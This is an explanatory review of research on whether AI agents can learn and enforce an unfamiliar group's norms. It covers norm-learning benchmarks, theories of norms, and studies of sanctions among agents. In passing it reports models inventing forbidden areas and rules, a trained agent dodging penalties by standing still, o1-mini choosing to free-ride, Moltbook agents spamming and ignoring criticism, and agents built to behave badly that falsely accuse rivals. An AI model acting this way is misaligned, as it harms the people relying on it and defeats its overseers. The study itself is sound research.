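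Rules that look pointless can also be useful. In parts of Latin America, people add a handful of ash when they cook maize, and most can say only that it is their tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A machine that removed every step it could not explain would have removed the ash. Circumstances can also change a rule's status. In a September 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield observed that a year earlier she would have broken a rule by going out in a mask.

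However, a machine should distinguish important rules from silly ones, even when both are enforced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes it would otherwise make. First, it would expect important rules to vary from place to place as much as silly ones. A robot that moves to a new care home should expect similar rules about medicines but different rules about armchairs. Second, when it could not follow every rule, it would compromise equally on all of them instead of giving up the silly ones first.

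Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens to a human group when many of its members are machines that take no part in silly rules. If people judge the health of their norms partly by watching bystanders, then a street full of self-driving cars that never react to a rude driver would give them less evidence. People might become less sure that others still enforce the rules that matter, even if nobody had stopped enforcing them. On the other hand, machines that enforced every silly rule without fail might make loose customs rigid, and people would learn little about one another from a rule that only machines upheld. The researchers leave both possibilities to future work.

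## Can current language models learn the norms of an unfamiliar group?

Language models are trained on text about so many human norms that their behaviour on familiar ones shows little about whether they can learn new ones. Invented silly rules make a better test, and Hadfield and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have used them in two studies, *Reading the Room* and *NormGym*.

### Norms that models have read about

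Even when norms are familiar, models often fail to apply what they have learned. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed models first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, so staying safe conflicts with helping. People got both answers right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

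*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models follow norms that nobody mentions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned actions for a simulated agent in 550 scenes. The agent could always reach its goal by either following or breaking a norm, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Compliance rose to 43.9 per cent when they were reminded of the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8 per cent when they were given the exact rule.

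Gemini 3 Pro's failures seem to have come mostly from not detecting that the norms applied, rather than from lacking knowledge of them. Its compliance rose from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent when Zhao and colleagues described the relevant objects and positions in words, without mentioning any rule. Supplying five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5 per cent. The description gave the model considerable help, since a person had already picked out what mattered. But the result fits the MINT lab's suspicion that models reason well about norms when asked but miss them without a prompt.

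### Fitting in with a group chat

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested six models on hidden group norms in May, before either of the Johns Hopkins papers, though both of those claim to be the first of their kind. Each model joined a short group chat whose other members were characters played by another language model. In one example, students are discussing their exam results, and the group's norm is to answer bad news with a dark joke. A newcomer who offers sympathy breaks this norm, and the others may mock, ignore or correct him.

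After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone 84.3 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7 per cent of the time. The other four models ranged from 57.6 to 71.9 per cent. These rates show only that a model can detect that it has annoyed someone, because an apology counted even if the model hadn't worked out the norm. Models backed down less often after mockery (61.4 per cent) than after a direct rebuke (80.4 per cent).

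A better sign of learning is whether models benefit from watching other members. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm again in a smaller share of their later actions when other members had demonstrated it more often before the model's first violation (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear relationship. Learning seems the more likely explanation. A model whose usual manner suits the group would also break the norm late, after many demonstrations, and rarely afterwards, but that should have produced a correlation in all six models.

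The six models had trouble overriding their existing habits. Compliance was 99 per cent when a group used informal address but only 64 per cent when it used formal address. Jacniacki and Bilski used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, both to play the other members and to judge the results, so small differences between models mean little. The norms they tested also resemble those of real groups, so some, such as dark humour among students, could have appeared in a model's training data.

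### A rule for joining a debate

Wynn and colleagues used rules that a model is very unlikely to have read about. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, which answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two established members, both copies of GPT-5 nano. The established members follow one of 48 rules, such as including a musical note, starting every message with "gramblix", or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, they share their answers and reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, each replies only "No response."

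The newcomer works through 50 questions, at first only watching and then taking part more and more. The sanction is the same whatever was wrong with a message, so this is a severe form of the attribution problem. To work out what it did wrong, the newcomer has to compare its messages with the members'.

A newcomer with nothing but a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate part that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

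- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to match the way the members write, without ever stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** summarises the members' rule in a sentence or two and then edits the draft to fit.
- **Contrastive** compares the members' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused an answer.
- **Theory of Mind** also estimates what each member believes the rule to be.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit had the highest average norm-following rate, at 61 per cent. Infer + Edit, which makes a wrong edit if its summary of the rule is wrong, reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B but only 12 per cent on GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent on Qwen3 8B.

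The modules also followed rules more often when they only had to insert something, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase (61 per cent of the time), than when they had to use a word an exact number of times (17 per cent). Some of this gap is probably because counting rules are harder to carry out, since using "true" exactly twice is awkward even for a writer who knows the rule. But that difficulty can't easily explain why Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B opened with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, and with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time under an otherwise identical rule. A learner that tracked what the group enforces should find the two words about equally easy.

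The comparison with the memory-only newcomer is not entirely fair. Its instructions told it to revive the discussion if others would not engage, but did not mention a hidden rule. The instructions for three of the modules explained that members were following some convention, and two of these suggested looking for required symbols or formatting. Direct Edit's instructions told it to match the members' style. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what to look for rather than from having a separate module.

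### Copying what nobody enforces

In another experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer could in principle tell a habit from the rule, because every member followed the rule but not every member had the habit. The same comparison distinguishes the left door from the red bag.

The models mostly did not make that comparison. In general, the better a model followed the rule, the more it also copied the habits. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning bolt but also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements. It assigned the symbols invented purposes, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists.

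This is over-imitation, but it is not necessarily foolish, since a newcomer who is unsure whether the star matters loses nothing by including it. The copying score was also strict, because it counted a message as copying if it contained any one of several habits. The two modules that give the most weight to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied less than the others.

Wynn and colleagues therefore made it hard for the newcomer to copy everything the members did. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve steps of reasoning. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models, whereas a selective learner would have skipped the sonnet and still followed the rule. Both measures fell by more than half with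 Gemma 4 31B, which had followed the rules best.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying. This is plausible, because the drop was largest for the modules and models that had copied most. However, they report accuracy and norm-following for this experiment and infer the copying from those results. Long sonnets in the transcripts could also have made the rule harder to spot. Humans also copy to their own disadvantage, as the children who copied the diamond patterns did.

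### Fifty rules in a café

Li and colleagues studied the problem using movement instead of conversation. Their newcomer enters a café on a grid with other agents, which follow a simple planning program. It has two tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. If any agent breaks the hidden rule, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the rule, as much as it earns for completing both tasks.

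The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at every step it writes down what it thinks the rule is. At least one other agent does not know the rule, so the newcomer can see it being broken. Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's last statement of the rule and test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route would always break the rule. The newcomer passes a test only if it completes both tasks without breaking the rule. The scores below are percentages for tests in the same café.

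| Family of rules | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the rule | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination (16) | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
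| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own seats | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All (50) | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when it knew the rule, so it failed mainly because it hadn't learned the rule rather than because it couldn't follow one. The models mostly carried over what they had learned to places they had never seen, such as a library or a post office. In these new places, Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7 per cent. Four small models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café. The differences between families are less certain than the totals, because each model had one learning period per rule, which gives only 11 to 16 attempts at learning per family.

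The human score does not show that people are far better at this, because Li and colleagues kept only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, which makes about four people per rule. If each person had a 41 per cent chance of mastering any given rule, independently of the others, at least one person in a group of four would master it about 88 per cent of the time. The average person might therefore do no better than Opus 5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to check that people *can* solve the tasks, not to measure how well they usually do.

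They also trained simple neural networks by trial and error, one for each rule, over a million steps. Without penalties, one version of the network completed all its tasks but usually broke the rule. With penalties for breaches and collisions, it completed only 10.7 per cent of its tasks and spent more than half its steps waiting. An agent can avoid penalties by standing still, so a test of norm-following also has to check that the agent completes its tasks.

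### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that, their statements of the rule barely improved, although they kept breaking it and being sanctioned. Their statements improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. Most human participants reported learning mainly by watching others, or from both watching others and their own experience.

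In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none brought a sanction. Every breach in this café brings a sanction, unlike in most human groups, so one unpunished move should have been enough to refute the rule. The model abandoned the rule only after receiving a sanction itself.

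The design of the test may explain part of this. According to their description, the prompts report a model's own sanctions in text but show other agents' sanctions only as red crosses in the image. The model's memory also covers only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps that involved a sanction, so it loses most of the acceptable behaviour it has seen. A fairer comparison would report everyone's sanctions in the same words and keep a longer record.

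The models also stated rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to break each model's final statement into separate rules and label them. In Claude Opus 5's statements, 43 per cent of the rules were spurious, and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. For example, it correctly described a queue that bends left, but then invented an exit route and several forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's much simpler learner made the same kind of mistake. Extra rules may do no harm if they only make an agent more cautious, but a robot that invents forbidden areas will sooner or later fail to go where someone needs it.

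### Do stronger models copy less?

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just imitating the other agents. They chose eight rules on which it had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the main rule. This seems to contradict *Reading the Room*, where models copied habits freely.

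The main reason for caution is that the test used only the eight rules the model had already learned perfectly. The model had probably found strong evidence for those rules, so an extra habit was unlikely to mislead it. The test doesn't show what would have happened with the other 42 rules, which the model had learned less well. Even among the eight, its performance fell on both rules that forbade using a door. In one case, it took the agents' pauses as a sign of a rule about queueing and giving way.

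The two studies also measure different things. In the debate, any use of "velmish" counts as copying, even if it does no harm. In the café, an agent could copy everyone's pauses and still get a perfect score, as long as it finished its tasks without breaking the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores therefore do not show that it copied nothing.

The café also makes it easier to tell what feedback refers to, because a red cross appears right after the forbidden move, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message of up to 200 words. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that ran the debate modules. It may well be more selective, but finding out would require putting it in the debate or testing it in the café on rules it has only half learned.

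### Can training fix it?

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 rules and tested it on 17 others from the same families, so that it could not succeed by memorising. They compared four kinds of training: picking the rule from a list, choosing an acceptable move, judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, and a mixture of the last two.

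Training improved performance on the exercises themselves. For example, accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But little of this improvement carried over to the café. The untrained model failed all 51 tests, three for each of 17 rules, and the best version, trained on the mixture, passed 7 (13.7 per cent).

Some of those successes may reflect better navigation rather than better learning, because the share of tasks the model completed also rose, from 23.5 to 44.1 per cent. After training, the model still hardly revised its idea of the rule when it watched other agents. It had learned to judge moves from a record of past behaviour and sanctions, but not to use that skill while pursuing its own goals. Larger models might benefit more from the same training, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

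### Easier and harder than real life

These are early results, largely from one research group. Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek worked on both papers, and nobody seems to have replicated either study or published a reply. Jacniacki and Bilski provide some independent support for the finding that stronger models adapt better, though they also used a simulated group. Neither Johns Hopkins study tested any model released since September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a new model could quickly change the conclusions.

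In some ways the tests are easier than joining a real group. Each community has one hidden rule that never changes, and all of its established members agree on it. In the café, sanctions are public, immediate and never mistaken.

In other ways the tests are unusually hard. Real norms often have a theme or history that helps people guess them, but a rule that a queue must zigzag has neither. A new employee at a care home can also ask a colleague where people usually sit, whereas the agents in the café cannot speak. The newcomer in the debate can write anything, but until it follows the rule, every message, including a question about the rule, gets the reply "No response."

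## Does norm learning need a mechanism of its own?

Wynn and colleagues gave their newcomer a separate module for norms, while Li and colleagues left each language model to work out the café's rule with its general abilities. A designer can likewise give an agent a component that looks for norms and applies them to whatever the agent is about to do, or let the agent learn a rule about queues the same way it learns where the counter is.

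Researchers have a similar dispute about people. Sripada and Stich propose that people have evolved machinery for norms. Heyes rejects this and thinks people start with general learning abilities and get the rest from their culture.

### Did evolution build a mechanism for norms?

The case for inborn machinery rests on four observations: norms exist in every society, they matter a great deal, they appear early in childhood, and people follow them even without a reward. Heyes accepts all four but doesn't think they show that the machinery is inborn. Reading also matters a great deal in many societies, and nobody evolved to read. Societies with similar problems could have arrived at norms independently. Early development would be good evidence only if children showed an ability before they'd had a chance to learn it, but adults start teaching children to share and help when they are infants.

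She also has evidence against a dedicated mechanism. Such a mechanism should separate what people approve of from what they commonly do, but people mix up the two throughout their lives. When children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listen to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another kind and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". Brain studies add some support, because finding out that others share one's opinion of a face or a piece of music activates the same reward system as food or money. This support is limited, since a specialised norm mechanism could also use that system to motivate people.

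In her account, the earliest compliance and enforcement come from general kinds of learning found in many animals. A Victorian child who stood up when an adult came in would get attention and smiles. After enough repetitions, standing up would feel good in itself, or become a habit that was hard to break.

Heyes uses "commentary" to mean what people say about right and wrong. It comes later and depends on rules that people can put into words. She thinks children learn from other people how to reason about such rules and how to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt or shame. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", meaning a specialised way of thinking that people acquire from their culture. As evidence, she cites findings that children use more modal verbs (words such as "must" and "should") when their parents do, and that scores on a test of moral reasoning rise with years of schooling.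 Both findings are correlations, and the first could partly reflect genes that parents and children share.

Heyes therefore agrees that adults have a mechanism specialised for norms, but not that they are born with it. Similarly, a neural network could develop such a mechanism in training without anyone having designed it.

Heyes also has to explain why three-year-olds correct a puppet. She suggests that the puppet's unfamiliar movement makes them uncomfortable, and that they have learned that words like "stop" and "must" change what others do. But in one of Rakoczy and colleagues' studies, the puppet, Max, built with the blocks every time, and children protested far more when he had said he would dax. Heyes could reply that building is surprising after someone has announced a different game. She proposes an experiment that would help settle the matter, in which children first earn rewards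 for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains the protests, these children should object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If they are defending a rule, the rewards should make little difference.

Critics of the cognitive gadgets theory object that such a useful ability would have become inborn. Even if people originally learned from one another how to think about norms, children who needed less teaching would have had an advantage, so selection would have favoured genes that reduced the need for teaching. This process is called genetic assimilation.

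Heyes answers that learning from others may have been so easy and reliable that these genes brought little benefit. She also discusses fear of snakes, a standard example of inborn learning. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, but a learned fear of snakes fades at the same rate as one of something harmless. In her view, genes have changed what people notice much more than how they learn from it. This is a good answer to the claim that assimilation *must* have happened, but evidence about snakes can't rule it out for norms.

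### Which chieftain does the group obey?

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested a separate component in an AI agent two years before the debate and café experiments. Hadfield was one of the researchers. The agents, which run on GPT-4, live in a farming community called Skymeadow and can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. The community does best if everyone harvests the same crop, whichever it is. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce what people should pick. The established members follow a fixed program and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. A newcomer arrives with the instruction to "be a good citizen".

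The chieftains announce their rules, so the newcomer only has to find out which chieftain, if any, the others obey. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, it is looking for the group's classification institution. An agent that knows which chieftain counts can switch crops as soon as he does, without waiting to see who gets criticised. It also needs to see fewer sanctions than Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, which learned from a public record of every zap.

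For each action the newcomer is considering, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. A chieftain's weight falls when his predicted verdict differs from the community's. Suppose three chieftains recommend apples, bananas and plums, each starts with a weight of 1, and each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight.

| Fruit | Would the community criticise it? | Apple chieftain | Banana chieftain | Plum chieftain |
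|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plums | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apples | No | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After three comparisons, the apple chieftain has two thirds of the total weight, so his announcements count for more than the other two's combined.

In one experiment, a single chieftain recommended apples, but the established members all picked another fruit and criticised anyone who picked apples. When there was only one established member, the newcomer with the module often picked apples anyway, especially when it had more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five established members, it almost never did. A newcomer without the module went on picking many apples despite the criticism.

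The other experiment had several chieftains, and the established members all obeyed the same one. The newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every version. The newcomer without the module often failed to settle on the right fruit, particularly when there were few members to criticise it.

The module clearly helped, but the test was easy in some ways. Each run lasted only four to eight rounds before the newcomer's behaviour settled, and Sarkar and colleagues ran each version three times. The module also prompted the newcomer to consider what the community would criticise. A fairer comparison would have put the same question to the newcomer without the module.

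What agents said in the game could be misleading. In one sample transcript, four agents urge one another to diversify the harvest, but then all four pick bananas.

### Norms as patterns to complete

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, have developed a theory of norms that relies entirely on general learning. They published it in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and revised it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They model a person as if she had a language model in her head. She predicts what someone like her would do and then does it.

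She may reach that prediction by answering a series of questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Each answer becomes part of the context for the next. The theory doesn't require people to ask these questions consciously.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples. The most likely continuation of this description is that Alice eats the apple, so she does, and the episode goes into her memory. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably have a stronger effect. It would also come to mind in many more situations, while Bob's request matters only in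 this one.

If a plate were on the table instead of the banana, Alice wouldn't need a rule against eating it. The knowledge that plates aren't for eating is already in the weights of her network, the numbers that training has adjusted.

Leibo and colleagues use the same difference to distinguish two kinds of norm. Explicit norms, such as laws, are rules that people can state. People have to retrieve them from memory, much as a language model adapts to instructions in its prompt without changing its weights. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to put into words. Repetition has built them into long-term memory, which corresponds to the model's weights. An explicit norm can become implicit with enough practice.

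When the two conflict, the theory predicts that the implicit norm will usually win, because argument changes weights much less than repetition. Jacniacki and Bilski's results fit this prediction. The models in their group chats had more trouble with formal than informal address, presumably because their training had made them informal.

### What a sanction does in this theory

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a sanction works by making someone worse off. In the theory of appropriateness, a sanction is information that changes which action seems likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Alice's chance of eating the apple is 0.7 and her chance of eating the banana is 0.2. She then remembers seeing someone scold a man for eating an apple, and the chances change to 0.3 and 0.6, even though the scolding wasn't directed at her.

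This explains how people can learn norms from gossip. If a woman tells her friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. People also have to learn what counts as a sanction, since an offensive hand gesture means nothing to someone who has never seen it. In this theory, behaviour becomes normative when people who are mostly strangers to one another customarily respond to it with approval or to its opposite with disapproval.

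The theory assumes no built-in reward or preferences. Alice's liking for apples is only a description of herself that she has learned from experience, and it could change. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but they think pattern completion can explain those effects too. They see even weighing costs and benefits as a procedure that people learn and that some communities expect of their members. For example, an economist would have trouble publishing a paper that ignored it.

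They consider this simpler than theories in which a researcher has to specify what everyone wants. It uses a single mechanism, but much of the complexity has moved into the network, because a model trained on human writing has already learned a huge amount about what people want. The theory also risks explaining too much, because almost anything Alice did could be the most likely continuation of *some* set of memories. To test it, a researcher would have to specify the memories and the network in advance.

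### What the tests favour

If norm learning needs its own component, adding one should help with most kinds of rule, and even strong models should learn norms poorly without it. If general learning is enough, models should get better at learning norms as they become more capable, and their errors should be similar to the ones they make when learning other things.

The tests partly support both sides. In the debate, even a strong model mostly failed without a module, but the best module on average was Direct Edit, which is very close to pattern completion because it only matches the members' style. In the café, the strongest models needed no separate module to do far better than the small ones, although they had to write down their idea of the norm at every step, which served part of the function of a module.

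Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. The models in the café learned little from seeing others sanctioned, which counts against the conjecture, at least for current models. In the debate, the newcomer with only a memory also failed, and it resembles the agents in their theory. But the weights of these newcomers never changed, so no norm could become implicit. Their memories were also short, whereas a person in a new job has months of practice, with sleep in between.

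Pattern completion easily explains why the models in the debate copied habits that nobody enforced, because a model that sees a star in message after message will tend to add one, whether or not anyone objects when it is missing. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who in their view copy pointless actions because they take them for norms. The contrast may be less sharp than they suggest, because the children who condemned an unusual taste in music also treated a common habit as a rule.

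Even where a prompted module succeeds, a model might be able to learn to do the same thing in training. The modules in the orchard and the debate are themselves language models following instructions, so their success shows that a language model can already do much of the task when prompted. Training might teach a model to ask itself what the community would criticise, just as the people in Leibo and colleagues' theory learn which questions to ask themselves. Li and colleagues got a disappointing result from training, but that doesn't rule this out, since they trained only one small model. To decide between the two designs, researchers would need to compare two agents with the same hints, memory and computing time, only one of which is also trained on many different groups.

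Even if norm learning doesn't require a separate module, one could still be worth building because engineers could read the norm it had inferred and correct a mistake without retraining the whole agent. However, a module that only edits finished drafts acts too late for some norms. It can add a missing lightning bolt to a message, but a care robot that has planned its route through a room full of sleeping residents needs a new plan.

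### What human evolution would imply for engineers

If Sripada and Stich are right that evolution built a mechanism for norms, learning norms from scratch was probably slow or unreliable for human children, who have little experience and can't safely make many serious mistakes. That wouldn't mean a machine needs the same mechanism. A language model has been trained on far more text about human norms than any child could read, and its designers can let it practice in thousands of groups. The inborn mechanism might also suit life in small bands better than the work of an agent that deals with a different company every hour.

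If Heyes is right, general learning can be enough for people, but they are born with a tendency to attend to faces and voices and a strong response to social rewards. They then spend years among people who smile at them, scold them and talk to them about what they did. In one study she cites, 10- to 15-year-olds made more progress in moral reasoning when parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood. An engineer copying this would focus less on adding a norm-learning module than on what the model attends to and who explains its mistakes to it.

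## Do sanctions work on AI agents, and should agents impose them?

Whether a sanction works on an AI agent depends on what it changes in the agent. A child whose parent explains why a remark was rude can still remember the explanation the next day, but an AI agent often can't. For example, if a care robot walks into a resident's room without knocking and she tells it off, it may knock for the rest of the afternoon but walk straight in the next morning, because its software kept nothing from the conversation.

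### What a sanction changes

Developers can sanction a model during training by giving an unwanted action a lower score. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make that action less likely. This works in simple simulations, such as the game with the poisonous berry. The change lasts and applies to every robot that runs on the model. However, the developers choose the penalty, and the resident's complaint may never reach them.

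A correction in conversation only adds text to the model's context. The models that Jacniacki and Bilski tested often backed down after a sanction, but each group chat started with an empty history and lasted at most eight turns, so the results don't show whether a model would behave better in the next chat. An agent that keeps notes could carry the lesson into later chats if it recorded the right lesson.

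People can also refuse to deal with an agent, or a platform can suspend its account. The agent can learn from this only if it notices the loss and can trace it to something it did. Otherwise, whoever runs the agent has to learn from it. A firm whose purchasing agent keeps losing suppliers has good reason to rewrite the agent's instructions, even if the agent never works out what went wrong.

Finally, a platform can permanently expel an agent, or the agent's owner can switch it off. The agent learns nothing from either, although the threat might deter an agent that knows about it and has to stay to finish its task.

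| Sanction | What it changes | Can the agent learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The weights, and so every copy of the model | Yes, and the change lasts |
| Correction in conversation | The text the model is working from | Yes, until that text is gone |
| Loss of access or partners | What the agent is able to do | Only if it notices and finds the cause |
| Removal | Whether the agent is there at all | No |

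Unlike training penalties and corrections, removing an agent or taking away its access protects other people even if the agent learns nothing.

A rebuke can change what a model does next even if the model has nothing to lose, which fits Leibo and colleagues' view that sanctions work as information. They also distinguish unidirectional sanctioning, in which people correct machines, from bidirectional sanctioning, in which machines also correct people. Most of the evidence so far comes from agents that sanction one another.

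### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

In each round, the agents first chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens. They could spend one of these to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token. If all seven agents joined this group and contributed everything, each would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

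A contributor gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it puts in, so an agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains about 15. If each of the other six agents spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, and free-riding would leave it worse off. But each of the six would be better off if the others did the punishing.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
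|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (by the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, since its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

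This evidence is too weak to show that reasoning makes models selfish. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and are now well out of date, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran two of the versions only once. The instructions also didn't tell the agents what to aim for, and maximising their own tokens is a reasonable guess at the game's purpose.

The results are also weak evidence about whether punishment works on these agents, because every model preferred to reward. Llama's groups cooperated while punishing about once for every 17 rewards, so the threat of punishment probably didn't keep them contributing. The o3-mini agents at medium reasoning effort always chose the group with sanctions, but kept contributing about half their tokens whatever happened. The experimenters also reshuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could single out a persistent free-rider.

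### Objecting to an agent that never comes back

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents can post, provides a less artificial setting. In February 2026, agents flooded it with posts for a token-trading scheme. On one day they published 356,389 of these, 96 per cent of everything posted. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs".

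Some complaints came from communities that had received none of the spam. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents enforce norms across communities, though agents that posted there could have seen the spam elsewhere on the site. The researchers counted complaints but did not check whether the spammers stopped.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied how those who are challenged respond. They compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, searching for challenges that used phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". The person challenged returned to the discussion 40.9 per cent of the time on Reddit, compared with 1.2 per cent on Moltbook. The Moltbook author returned, continued the exchange and properly addressed the criticism in only 4 of 1,005 cases, compared with 34.4 per cent of cases on Reddit.

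The true gap between Reddit and Moltbook is probably smaller. Only 22 per cent of the comments the search found on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66 per cent on Reddit. After correction for this difference, challenges drew a reply from anyone about 11 times as often on Reddit as on Moltbook, instead of 33 times. The Moltbook data also cover only three weeks on a new site, although the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues used only the first six months of each Reddit community.

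In a separate experiment, four models faced the same criticisms, but the setup varied in whether a model could see the text, was notified, and could take more than one turn. GPT-5.4 clarified, conceded or apologised in 40.9 per cent of cases when it could see the criticism, 7.8 per cent when it saw no text, and 7.3 per cent when it saw a comment of the same length that didn't challenge it. Notifications helped three of the models but slightly hurt the fourth.

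So the agents on Moltbook could probably have responded well to criticism if they had read it. A platform can easily fix this by showing agents the criticism. But an agent that responds well to criticism may not change its behaviour afterwards. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared Moltbook agents' later posts with their earlier ones and found that the later posts were no closer to the popular earlier posts than to the unpopular ones. The agents apparently learned nothing from upvotes and comments about what to write, perhaps because their software didn't carry the feedback over to the next post.

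### When agents accuse one another

When a platform acts on reports, agents can get ahead by falsely accusing their rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three simulated settings. In one, marketing agents compete for votes from simulated users. In another, chatbots compete to give the answer users prefer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake and can wipe out its fish. Each setting has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent can report another.

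Half the agents in every simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing or fish. They made others by instructing a model to behave badly, in some cases telling it only to win at all costs.

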